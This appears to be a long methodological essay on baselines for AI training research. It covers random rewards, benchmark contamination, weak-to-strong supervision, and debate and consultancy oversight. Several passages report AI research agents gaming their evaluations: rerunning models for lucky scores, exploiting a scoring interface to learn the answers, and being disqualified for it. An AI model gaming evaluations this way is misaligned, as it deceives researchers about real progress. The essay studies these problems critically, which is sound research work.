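Qwen may have seen MATH-500 during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that Qwen's web data included GitHub repositories, some of which store benchmark problems with their solutions. If Qwen did see MATH-500, random rewards might work by helping it recall memorized answers. The alternative explanation the paper considers is that Qwen is simply better at mathematics than Llama, in which case random rewards should also work on unpublished problems.

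One check for memorization is to show a model only the beginning of a question and see whether it can produce the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite figures showing that Qwen reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by getting the model to retrieve the answers.

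Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tried to establish that link. They compared the original Qwen model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on uninformative rewards. On MATH-500, the trained version was better at predicting the correct answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. They interpret this as a shortcut from particular questions to stored answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues also found neurons in Qwen's middle layers that they could strengthen or weaken to raise or lower its score on contaminated questions.

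However, their method partly assumes its conclusion. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question that the model newly solved by writing code.

On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated comparison, accuracy rose only slightly. It rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and they suggest the model had become better at laying out its solutions. So even in the study that makes the strongest case for memorization, a small part of the gain looks like ordinary elicitation.

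### Do random rewards need a strong model?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Their formula for the damage that random rewards do in a group of G answers, of which c are correct, is

average damage = c(G − c) / G

Damage here means the advantage that correct answers lose compared with true rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 answers, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Its variance also falls as more answers are correct, which fits the steadier training curves of stronger models.

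But the formula gives the same 1.75 when only two answers are correct. The average damage also equals the advantage that true rewards would have given the correct answers, so random rewards leave them with no advantage on average. This may explain why a strong model has less to lose and fluctuates less, but not why its accuracy should go up.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model previously trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, but its training broke down at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, although it may have already seen the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when trained on harder contest problems.

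Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains. Their result for the smaller Qwen model suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce them. But the Llama result can't show that gains occur without it, because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and its teacher. The distilled model was also limited to 8,192 tokens per answer, so it may have gained partly by learning to finish within that limit.

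According to Yan and colleagues' summary, *Mirage or Method?* makes the related point that how well a model already fits a task can mislead researchers about what reinforcement learning does.

### A starting score that was too low

All of these explanations depend on the gain being large. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards, and found that many of the starting scores were well below those in official releases or standardized tests. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the random-reward study reported a starting score of 49.4%, while standardized testing gave about 64%. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

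The causes they suggest are an unsuitable answer format, a program that fails to find the final answer, poor sampling settings, or a length limit that is too short. Reinforcement learning can fix problems like these without making the model any better at mathematics. Other experiments by Shao and colleagues support the criticism, since their sentence about Python brought the untrained model to 64.4%. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that a prompt of unrelated placeholder text beat the default prompt by 19.4 points.

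The next table keeps the trained scores at 70.8% for random rewards and 78.5% for true ones, and changes only the starting point.

| Prompt for the untrained model | Starting score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from true rewards | Random gain as a share of true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| Begins with a sentence about Python | 64.4% | 6.4 | 14.1 | 45% |
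| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 | 21% |

Nearly all of the apparent benefit of random rewards disappears with the best of these prompts. The researchers presumably noticed the placeholder prompt because it scored well, so 68.8% may be a little too high. The advantage of true rewards over random ones is 7.7 points in every row, which is a good reason to compare the two trained models directly.

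One reader of the critique objected that the table is fair only if a better prompt would not also improve the trained models. If a better test setup added 15 points to every model, the gain from random rewards would still be 21.4 points. Testing both models in the same improved setup would settle the matter. The critics agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

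Yan and colleagues later tested a trained model from the random-reward project alongside the original, untrained model. MATH-500 showed one of the two largest changes, so the gain doesn't come only from comparing numbers from different laboratories. It could still come largely from a prompt that works poorly for the untrained model.

Some comparisons in the critique are also uneven, because Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts while some of the trained models were given no examples. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat a few-shot prompt, which takes almost no effort. That is a reasonable test of whether training was worthwhile. For measuring net recovery, however, the prompt's worked examples could not include correct answers.

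### Noisy rewards

A weak supervisor's rewards fall somewhere between true and random. Gupta and Joshi summarize the quality of such rewards with

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that earn a reward) − (share of right answers that don't)

True rewards have a J of 1 and random rewards a J of 0. If errors in the reward depend only on whether the answer is right, then in theory a model learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

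In one study from their survey, researchers reversed the rewards for some of the questions while training the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. With true rewards, its MATH-500 score rose from 4.8% to 75.9%. With the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, they were right only slightly more often than wrong (J = 0.2), yet the model still reached 72.0%, achieving about 95% of the gain from true rewards. The control worked as it should here, since the model did not learn when the rewards were reversed for 50% of questions and were therefore uninformative (J = 0).

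Even so, the 67 points overstate what the labels add. The starting score of 4.8% suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the checker could read. True rewards teach the required format because only readable answers can earn them, while random rewards are equally likely for readable and unreadable answers. A format reward or a better prompt might have recovered many of those points without an answer key.

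Noise also affects models differently. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the same researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar contrast. They replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer to the same question. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted. Llama models got worse once half the key was wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in their pretraining data. In mathematics, Llama learned to match the corrupted key almost as fast as the clean one, which suggests it was memorizing answers.

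They also trained models on only eight problems. By the time the reward stopped rising, MATH-500 scores had improved by 29.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 10.8 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Runs with 2,048 problems did no better on the mathematics tests at that point, although they could keep improving afterwards. Eight answers can't contain much mathematics, so the Qwen result looks like elicitation. A random-reward run on the same eight problems would show whether even those answers were necessary.

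Further training can narrow the difference between the families. Rahman and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.2 3B another 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model then improved when it was trained on eight problems, when 70% of the answer key was wrong, and when rewards came from majority votes. Fine-tuning on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not produce these gains when problems were scarce or rewards came from majority votes. This is the best evidence that a model's earlier training decides how much it can gain from poor rewards, because the researchers changed that training themselves instead of comparing two companies' models.

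### Rewards from the model itself

Majority voting, the reinforcement-learning version of self-labelling, is usually a stronger baseline than random rewards, but it is less dependable than the 27.1-point gain for Qwen suggests. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, majority-vote rewards improved only models with specialized mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer, which guarantees perfect agreement. Rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

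The timing of the vote probably matters. Shao and colleagues took the vote once, before training, so the model couldn't raise its reward by changing the majority answer. If the vote is repeated during training, the model can raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, even if that answer is wrong. Repeated relabelling caused similar collapses in Shrivastava and colleagues' self-labelling runs. A fair baseline should use fixed votes or stop training at a step chosen in advance.

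These baselines can also contain more supervision than their names suggest. Before training, Rahman and colleagues dropped every problem that a model solved in none or all of 16 attempts. This filtering sensibly avoids wasted updates, but it uses the answer key, so their majority-vote runs were not entirely label-free.

Random feedback can help even without training. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts reward messages in the prompt and never changes the model's parameters, so clipping can't explain any gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, uninformative messages did better than the plain baseline but worse than messages based on majority agreement. The paper suggests that on hard questions, where the model is usually wrong, telling it that it is wrong makes it try again. The comparison shows why a control should keep the extra attempts and change only the messages.

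### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure ability that a model has but doesn't yet use. They train the model with coin-flip rewards for a fixed number of steps and take the average gain over several runs as the measure. They prove that if no decision during training depends on the checker, replacing it with any other checker would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged. A gain under those conditions therefore can't come from correctness information in the rewards.

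Their main tests used snapshots of OLMo 2 7B and newly generated arithmetic problems. Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the more specialized stage that follows, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

The problems were synthetic, so the model can't have memorized their answers. It also started at only 13.5%, so it wasn't a strong model. These results are evidence that contamination isn't the only explanation and that random rewards can help models that aren't already accurate.

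In another experiment, Mao and colleagues fixed the answers and their random rewards in advance, then used them to train two snapshots. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

| Snapshot that wrote the answers | Snapshot trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
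| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

With the same answers and rewards, the later snapshot gained more on average. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both snapshots, so it can't explain the difference. Something about the model itself must affect how it responds to the training.

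The instructions also affected the scores. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later snapshot that started at 20.5%. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Scores stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the prompt contained only random tokens.

The 80.0% in the table needs careful reading because the best of the 16 runs accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained in total. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. A researcher who started one such run would most likely see almost no benefit.

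Picking the best run requires true answers, because the random rewards don't identify it. The proof doesn't cover this selection step. Choosing one run out of 16 takes at most four bits of information, and a few dozen labelled questions would probably be enough to spot a model at 80% among others near 14%. Even a mediocre supervisor might provide that little supervision, yet in this experiment it added far more than the random training alone.

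The label-free baseline is therefore the average final score, 18.0%. If a weak supervisor's rewards brought the same model to 60%, the supervisor would have added 42 points. If the best random run were the baseline, the same result would count as a loss of 20 points.

Even the average gain from random rewards varies a great deal between snapshots. Mao and colleagues tested 12 snapshots from mid-training, and the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points, exceeding 10 points at only three of them. A random-reward result for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

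### When is the control informative?

The summary published with *Spurious Rewards* at a 2026 conference recommends using spurious rewards as diagnostic controls and testing on several model families. The control is most useful when the untrained model already has a good prompt and the test questions are new. Otherwise, random rewards may fix the answer format or bring back memorized answers, and researchers could mistake either effect for latent mathematical ability. Researchers also need to do several runs, set the number of steps beforehand, and report the average.

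Coin-flip rewards produce updates on questions that training with real rewards would skip. With real rewards, GRPO makes no update on a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, but 16 coin flips come out the same only once in about 33,000 groups. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers in each group is a closer match, because it produces updates on the same questions as real training. The expected update is still zero before clipping. This control can isolate what the placement of the rewards adds, but it isn't a label-free baseline because it needs the real rewards.

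If random rewards do as well as a supervisor's rewards on new questions, the supervisor was unnecessary for that model and task. A poor result with random rewards, as with most Llama and OLMo models, is harder to interpret, because a prompt, a format reward or a fixed majority vote might still draw out existing ability that random rewards don't.

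## How do hidden labels and dataset shortcuts inflate the score?

The controls described so far divide a student's score between the supervisor's labels and the ability the model already had, but some of the score can come from neither. Researchers who check their runs against the answer key can leak information from it into the method, and the way a dataset was built can make the right answers easy to guess. Both problems can raise the baselines as well as the student's score, so a supervisor can look more or less useful than it is.

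### Choosing with the answer key

When a supervisor was much weaker than its student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's true accuracy rise and then fall during training as the student learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the step with the best true accuracy raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over choosing the step by accuracy on held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 5 points over training to the end.

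Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to choose the stopping point with ground-truth labels, and they used weak labels instead for their main language results. They also note that noise may make the best scores slightly too high.

Ten points of PGR can matter a lot once there is a good baseline. Suppose a label-free baseline has a PGR of 0.60 and the student reaches 0.65 with a fair stopping rule. Net recovery is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. Stopping on true labels would raise the student to 0.75 and net recovery to 0.375, three times as high, with the same weak labels. Researchers who have true labels can still use them for stopping, as long as they count them as supervision and let the baseline use them in the same way.

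An invalid step is easy to overlook when it is combined with a valid one. In reward modelling, plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues reached 30–40% by first training on the text of the replies, which is a fair method, and then using true labels to decide when to stop training, which isn't. They explain this clearly, but quoting the 30–40% alone would overstate what weak supervision achieved.

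Tuning a method against the true labels also inflates the score. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against these labels many times during development. To limit the effect, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process, and tuned their training settings on only eight of the 22 datasets.

AI agents can try far more versions of a method than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents search for training methods to reduce each of ten failures, such as deception and flattery. They warn that the winning score is the best of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of one point, the highest score would average about 2.6 points too high. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a 20-point gap between supervisor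 and ceiling, that would add 0.13 to PGR.

Some agents sought this kind of luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, an agent had rerun the same model to try for a better score.

### A consistency rule that contains the answers

True labels can also leak into a method through its consistency rules. On GSM8K, researchers can apply ICM's rule without the true labels, because they can see when two solutions have different final answers. But on TruthfulQA, the original ICM study took its rule from the true labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise.

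Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to keep their results comparable. They illustrate the leak with a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The dataset includes the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all labelled false. The first three are obviously wrong because they are capitals. Suppose a model gives London a 2% chance of being right, Rome and Moscow 5% each, and Saint Petersburg 70%. The table shows the most probable set of labels under different rules, assuming the four probabilities are independent.

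| Rule | Combinations of labels allowed | Most probable combination | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Only Saint Petersburg is true | 3 of 4 |
| At most one city can be the biggest | 5 | Only Saint Petersburg is true | 3 of 4 |
| All four have the same label (from the key) | 2 | All are false | 4 of 4 |

A reader could infer from the answers alone that at most one is true, but applying that rule doesn't correct the model's mistake. The rule from the key does correct it, even though the model has no information that Saint Petersburg is wrong. Four true-or-false labels hold at most four bits of information, and the rule from the key supplies three of them.

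The leak doesn't help every method. Shrivastava and colleagues used a repair step that finds the answer the model rates highest, then marks it and every answer with the same true label as "True" and the rest as "False". If the highest-rated answer is Saint Petersburg, all four labels are wrong.

The TruthfulQA experiment in which ICM nearly matched true labels therefore needs to be rerun with rules that people could apply without the answer key. If the leak raised ICM's score, using ICM as the label-free baseline would make a weak supervisor look less useful than it is.

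### Answers in the pretraining text

The SciQ dataset contains simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's training text included similar ones. SciQ is one of the datasets behind their concern about pretraining leakage.

A model may have seen a test's answers in training even if it never saw the test itself. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset of exercise-bike records that was absent from a model's training data. One task was to name the day of the week for a given date, and 844 unrelated training records contained matching dates and days. The model could recall these pairs instead of calculating the day, and a search for copied test rows would have found nothing.

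HellaSwag, another of the 22 language datasets, may have a similar problem. The task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Some passages come from the how-to website WikiHow and others from descriptions of videos. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the model Gemma 2 2B scored 77.7% on the WikiHow passages and 63.2% on the video descriptions. WikiHow pages are probably common in pretraining data, but *Gaperon* cautions that models may also be better at that kind of passage.

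Experiments that plant the answers give stronger evidence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added benchmark questions with their correct answers to a model's pretraining data, repeating each one between 4 and 144 times. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. The effect faded as training continued but was still measurable for the questions repeated 144 times.

Fine-tuning can bring out what a model memorized. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models that had seen leaked benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning increased their advantage on the leaked mathematics and coding questions, but gave them no extra skill on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. A student fine-tuned on weak labels might likewise recall answers that a prompted model doesn't, and researchers would credit the supervisor with the difference. Self-labelling is a fairer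 baseline than prompting because it also includes fine-tuning.

### Weak supervision without written answers

Burns and colleagues' image experiment avoids this kind of leakage because its DINO models were pretrained without category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, to train probes on the DINO models, and the researchers tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs. The table adds a second DINO model and uses random guessing, at 0.1% accuracy, as the baseline for net recovery.

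| DINO model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 | 0.86 |

Net recovery is higher than PGR because a probe with no labels can only guess. Guessing may be too low a baseline, which would make the weak labels look more necessary than they are. A label-free method could group similar photographs, so that the supervisor would only have to name each group. Comparing against that method would show how much of the 40,000 labels' value came from naming the groups.

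The experiment is good evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor even when the answers were not in its pretraining data. Yao and colleagues reach a compatible result in a mathematical model, where pretraining has to start the student close enough to the right solution. Training on weak labels then improves the student until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress.

The images are still a limited stand-in for superhuman knowledge, because people can easily recognize the objects and chose ImageNet's photographs to illustrate its categories. The more capable DINO model also recovered a smaller share of its gap, although it gained more points.

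### From 0.23 to 0.97

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study from April 2026 shows how hard it is to prevent these leaks. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data, and the others came from two separate benchmarks.

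The two researchers who set the human baseline tuned four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about;
- training on labels derived from the student's own zero-shot answers;
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

The best of these gave the PGR of 0.23 mentioned earlier. The agents that reached 0.97 were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They worked on the problem for five days and shared their code and findings, at a cost of about $18,000.

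The agents had no answer key, but they could submit test predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to make choices during development. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation, so any luck carried over from round to round. Agents also exploited the scoring interface to learn about the right answers. Anthropic reports that it disqualified the entries in which it caught agents gaming the set-up.

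### How much came from the student itself?

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The method that scored 0.97 isn't among them, so the highest score in the table is 0.93.

| Method | PGR | What the strong model contributes | What the weak labels contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised probe, then a search for consistent answers | 0.93 | A CCS probe, and a reward for confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies | The probe's sign, the weighting of examples and a first round of training |
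| Combining both models' opinions | 0.78 | Its own preference between the replies under several prompts | Evidence for or against that preference |
| Selecting examples by their activations | 0.75 | Activations that help pick half of the examples | The labels for training, and part of the selection |
| Confident labels first | 0.68 | No separate signal | The labels, and confidence scores that set the order of training |
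| Softening labels that are hard to learn | 0.62 | New predictions after training on weak labels, and a measure of how learnable each example is | The original labels behind those predictions |

The two highest-scoring methods in the table rely heavily on the student's own judgment. A simplified version of the combining method shows how this works. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, while a supervisor who is right 60% of the time picks reply B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

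(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the training label still favours A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the result would be 0.31 and the label would favour B. If it were right only half the time, the result would stay at 0.8, and the method would amount to self-labelling. The real version estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for each example, without an answer key.

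Training on the confident labels first uses none of the student's unsupervised opinions, yet it reached 0.68, while most of the human-tuned baselines reached only about 0.2. This suggests that the weak labels contain much more useful information than plain training extracts from them. Some of the lead may come from the agents' access to test scores, so the method would need a new test before anyone relied on that figure.

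### Shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data

The agents also found ways to solve two other tasks without using the supervisor or the student's latent ability. In the mathematics data, a model had to judge whether solutions were correct, and one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right.

Marking only the most common answer to each problem as correct can produce a high PGR without anyone checking the mathematics. Suppose, hypothetically, that each problem has ten solutions. On 80% of the problems, six solutions share the right answer and four are wrong, so the rule labels all ten correctly. On the other 20%, four solutions share a wrong answer, three have the right answer and three have other wrong answers, so the rule labels only the last three correctly. Overall accuracy is 86%. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 0.87.

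Counting the student's own repeated answers would be a legitimate form of self-labelling, but counting the answers in a ready-made set of solutions relies on the ability of whoever wrote them.

For the coding task, Wen and colleagues collected programs from several language models so that the style of any one model would matter less. An agent learned to group the programs by source model, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote their own tests and ran the programs against them, which is a sensible way to check code but doesn't measure weak supervision.

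The researchers had already tried to remove such patterns. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not predict correctness. They used chat preferences for the agents' main search because that dataset was harder to game, and reserved the mathematics and coding data to test whether the best methods transferred.

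### Did the methods transfer?

For the transfer tests, Wen and colleagues allowed new training settings but no other changes to the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The best method's results are good evidence that it didn't depend only on lucky choices made with the chat test set.

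Transfer results are weaker evidence that the supervisor's labels were responsible, since a good self-labelling method should transfer too. Wen and colleagues attribute the runner-up's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics. This suggests that the student's own ability was an important source of the gain.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system had a similar problem. The researchers used the method that combines both models' predictions, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat, rather than the one that reached 0.97. The method improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, within the noise. They found that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

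By the earlier calculation, if the student gives reply A only a 55% chance of being better and a supervisor who is right 60% of the time picks B, the combined probability that A is better falls to about 0.45. The label then follows the supervisor, so the method corrects nothing. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B, without letting it reason first.

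### The shuffled-label run

Wen and colleagues report no run with shuffled weak labels. A summary of the project's code, SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, lists five baseline methods, none of which shuffles the labels. Four are the methods the researchers tuned, and the fifth is a few-shot version of self-labelling that they left out of the main experiments. The comparison that would show how much the supervisor contributed to the 0.97 therefore seems to be missing.

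Shuffling the labels could mislead researchers about the 0.93 method, because its CCS probe takes its sign from the weak labels. With shuffled labels the sign is random, so accuracy might be 85% in one run and 15% in the next. Researchers could see the 50% average and conclude that all of the method's accuracy above chance came from the supervisor's labels, when the shuffled runs lacked only one bit of information, the correct sign. A fairer control would choose the sign with the student's own zero-shot answers and use shuffled labels everywhere else.

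If that control reached a PGR of 0.85, net recovery for the method that scored 0.93 would be 0.08/0.15, or 0.53. If the control did no better than the human-tuned methods, the evidence that the supervisor's labels help would be much stronger.

The method that combines both models' predictions would be easier to test. If the weak labels were shuffled, it should learn to ignore them and use the student's own predictions. Comparing that run with the original would isolate what the weak labels add.

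### Shortcut-only baselines and fresh data

A shortcut-only baseline measures how well a simple classifier scores when given only one suspicious feature, such as how many solutions share an answer, how long a reply is, or which model wrote a program. If the classifier scores well, a student could have scored well by using the same feature.

Some shortcuts, such as picking the most common answer, need no labels, so their scores can serve as label-free baselines. Others divide programs into groups but need labels to show which group is better. For these, we can fit a classifier that uses only the shortcut. Fitting it to true labels estimates how much the shortcut could contribute, while fitting it to the weak labels gives a better idea of what a student could have learned from its supervisor.

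A high shortcut score doesn't prove that the student used the shortcut. Researchers can check by testing the student on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Anthropic did this with political statements, where a model sorting by party gets different results from one sorting by truth. In the made-up mathematics example, the shortcut scores 30% on the problems where the most common answer is wrong. A student that checks the mathematics should do much better. Those problems may also be harder, so researchers should compare the student with the ceiling model on the same problems.

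New questions reduce the advantage a model gets from memorized answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 coding tasks but only 62.5% after researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. Some of the 13-point drop could be because the modified tasks are harder, so this kind of test works best with a second model for comparison, one that is unlikely to have seen the originals.

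New questions don't help much if researchers build the dataset the same way. Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data still worked on their out-of-distribution tests, which used contest problems and harder programming tasks. They recommend searching on several kinds of data at once and then testing on entirely new datasets.

Chen and colleagues built these precautions into their later study. Their agents had to improve several benchmarks, and the overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero. The researchers then used a benchmark hidden from the agents to choose among the leading methods, and evaluated the winner in open-ended conversations that they had not used to choose it. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalize.

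## Which baselines do studies of debate and human oversight need?

In weak-to-strong training, a supervisor labels the data without help. Other oversight methods use strong models to help the supervisor judge. For example, a person who can't check a legal argument alone might spot its flaw after reading an AI's criticism of it. With these methods, it is just as hard to tell where a good result came from, because a judge who gives the right answer may have already known it or may have copied it from a model that did.

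### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two strong models argue for opposing answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the truthful side wins when both argue as well as they can.

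In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Researchers normally assign the answer and make it the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would choose. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that in everyday use, one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Open consultancy is closer to this than consultancy with an assigned answer.

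Different comparisons remove different parts of the help that the judge receives:

| Comparison | What the judge has | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer baseline | The question | The help added to what the judge knew |
| Same-information baseline | The question and the debaters' source text | The arguments did more than pass on the text |
| Answer-only baseline | The question and the model's answer | The arguments helped the judge check the answer |
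| Open consultancy | The model's answer and its case for it | Hearing an opponent helped |
| Deference baseline | No say, since the model's answer always stands | The judge improved on the model |

### Why a consultant assigned the wrong side is easy to beat

In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, said that one AI judge had believed the lone arguing model about 90% of the time. Suppose a judge does this whether the consultant is right or wrong. If researchers assign the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

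0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

Now let the consultant choose its own answer, and suppose it chooses correctly 84% of the time. The same judge scores

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77%

Suppose also that the judge scores 65% alone and 70% after a debate. Debate then beats assigned consultancy by 20 points and the judge's own answers by 5, but it scores 7 points lower than open consultancy and 14 lower than always accepting the model's answer. A more knowledgeable model would widen the last two gaps, while assigned consultancy would stay at 50%.

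A report that gives only one of these comparisons can therefore mislead. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates between persuasive models, and 54% of the time in "debate-free tests". The 54% is the judges' unaided accuracy if they answered alone, but if they heard a consultant who was wrong half the time, it also depends on how often the consultant misled them.

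Assigned consultancy is useful for measuring whether the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. If the judge accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, accuracy under assigned consultancy is ½ + (a − b)/2. The difference a − b equals Gupta and Joshi's measure of reward quality, J. The credulous judge has a J of zero, so its verdicts would be useless as training rewards, even though its accuracy in open consultancy is 77%.

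A judge who always defers also has a J of zero. Deference is therefore the right baseline for testing whether a human check makes the final answers more accurate. To tell whether the judge can catch a model's mistakes, researchers also need to report a and b separately.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a tougher comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. The judge sees both sides of the argument but no exchange between them. In his talk, Michael said debate was still the only method in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate.

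### Passing on a text the judge cannot see

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) made the widest early comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in debates and consultancies on 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks. In three of the tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

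Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. Against the judge answering alone, the result depended on whether the debaters had a hidden article:

| Judge | Debaters have a hidden article | Text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
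| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example of how to use the baselines. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it received the article, so debate was a useful way to pass on part of the text but worse than providing all of it. An overseer can't always be given the evidence directly, because it may be far too long to read or may consist of skill rather than text. The tasks without an article are closer to the case where the evidence is skill, and debate produced little or no gain on them.

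Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They also suggest that their judges were at a disadvantage in debates, because developers train models to answer questions directly but seldom to judge arguments. Fine-tuning the judges on debates might help, but a fair comparison would then give the direct-answer baseline extra training too.

They also reused their data to study open consultancy and open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose and its opponent argues for the other. The deference baselines are Gemini 1.5 Pro's own accuracy when choosing an answer: 88% on the questions with a hidden article, 84% on the other text questions and 71% on those with images. In open consultancy, judges did well when the model was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, they noticed far more of its mistakes but rejected more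 of its correct answers.

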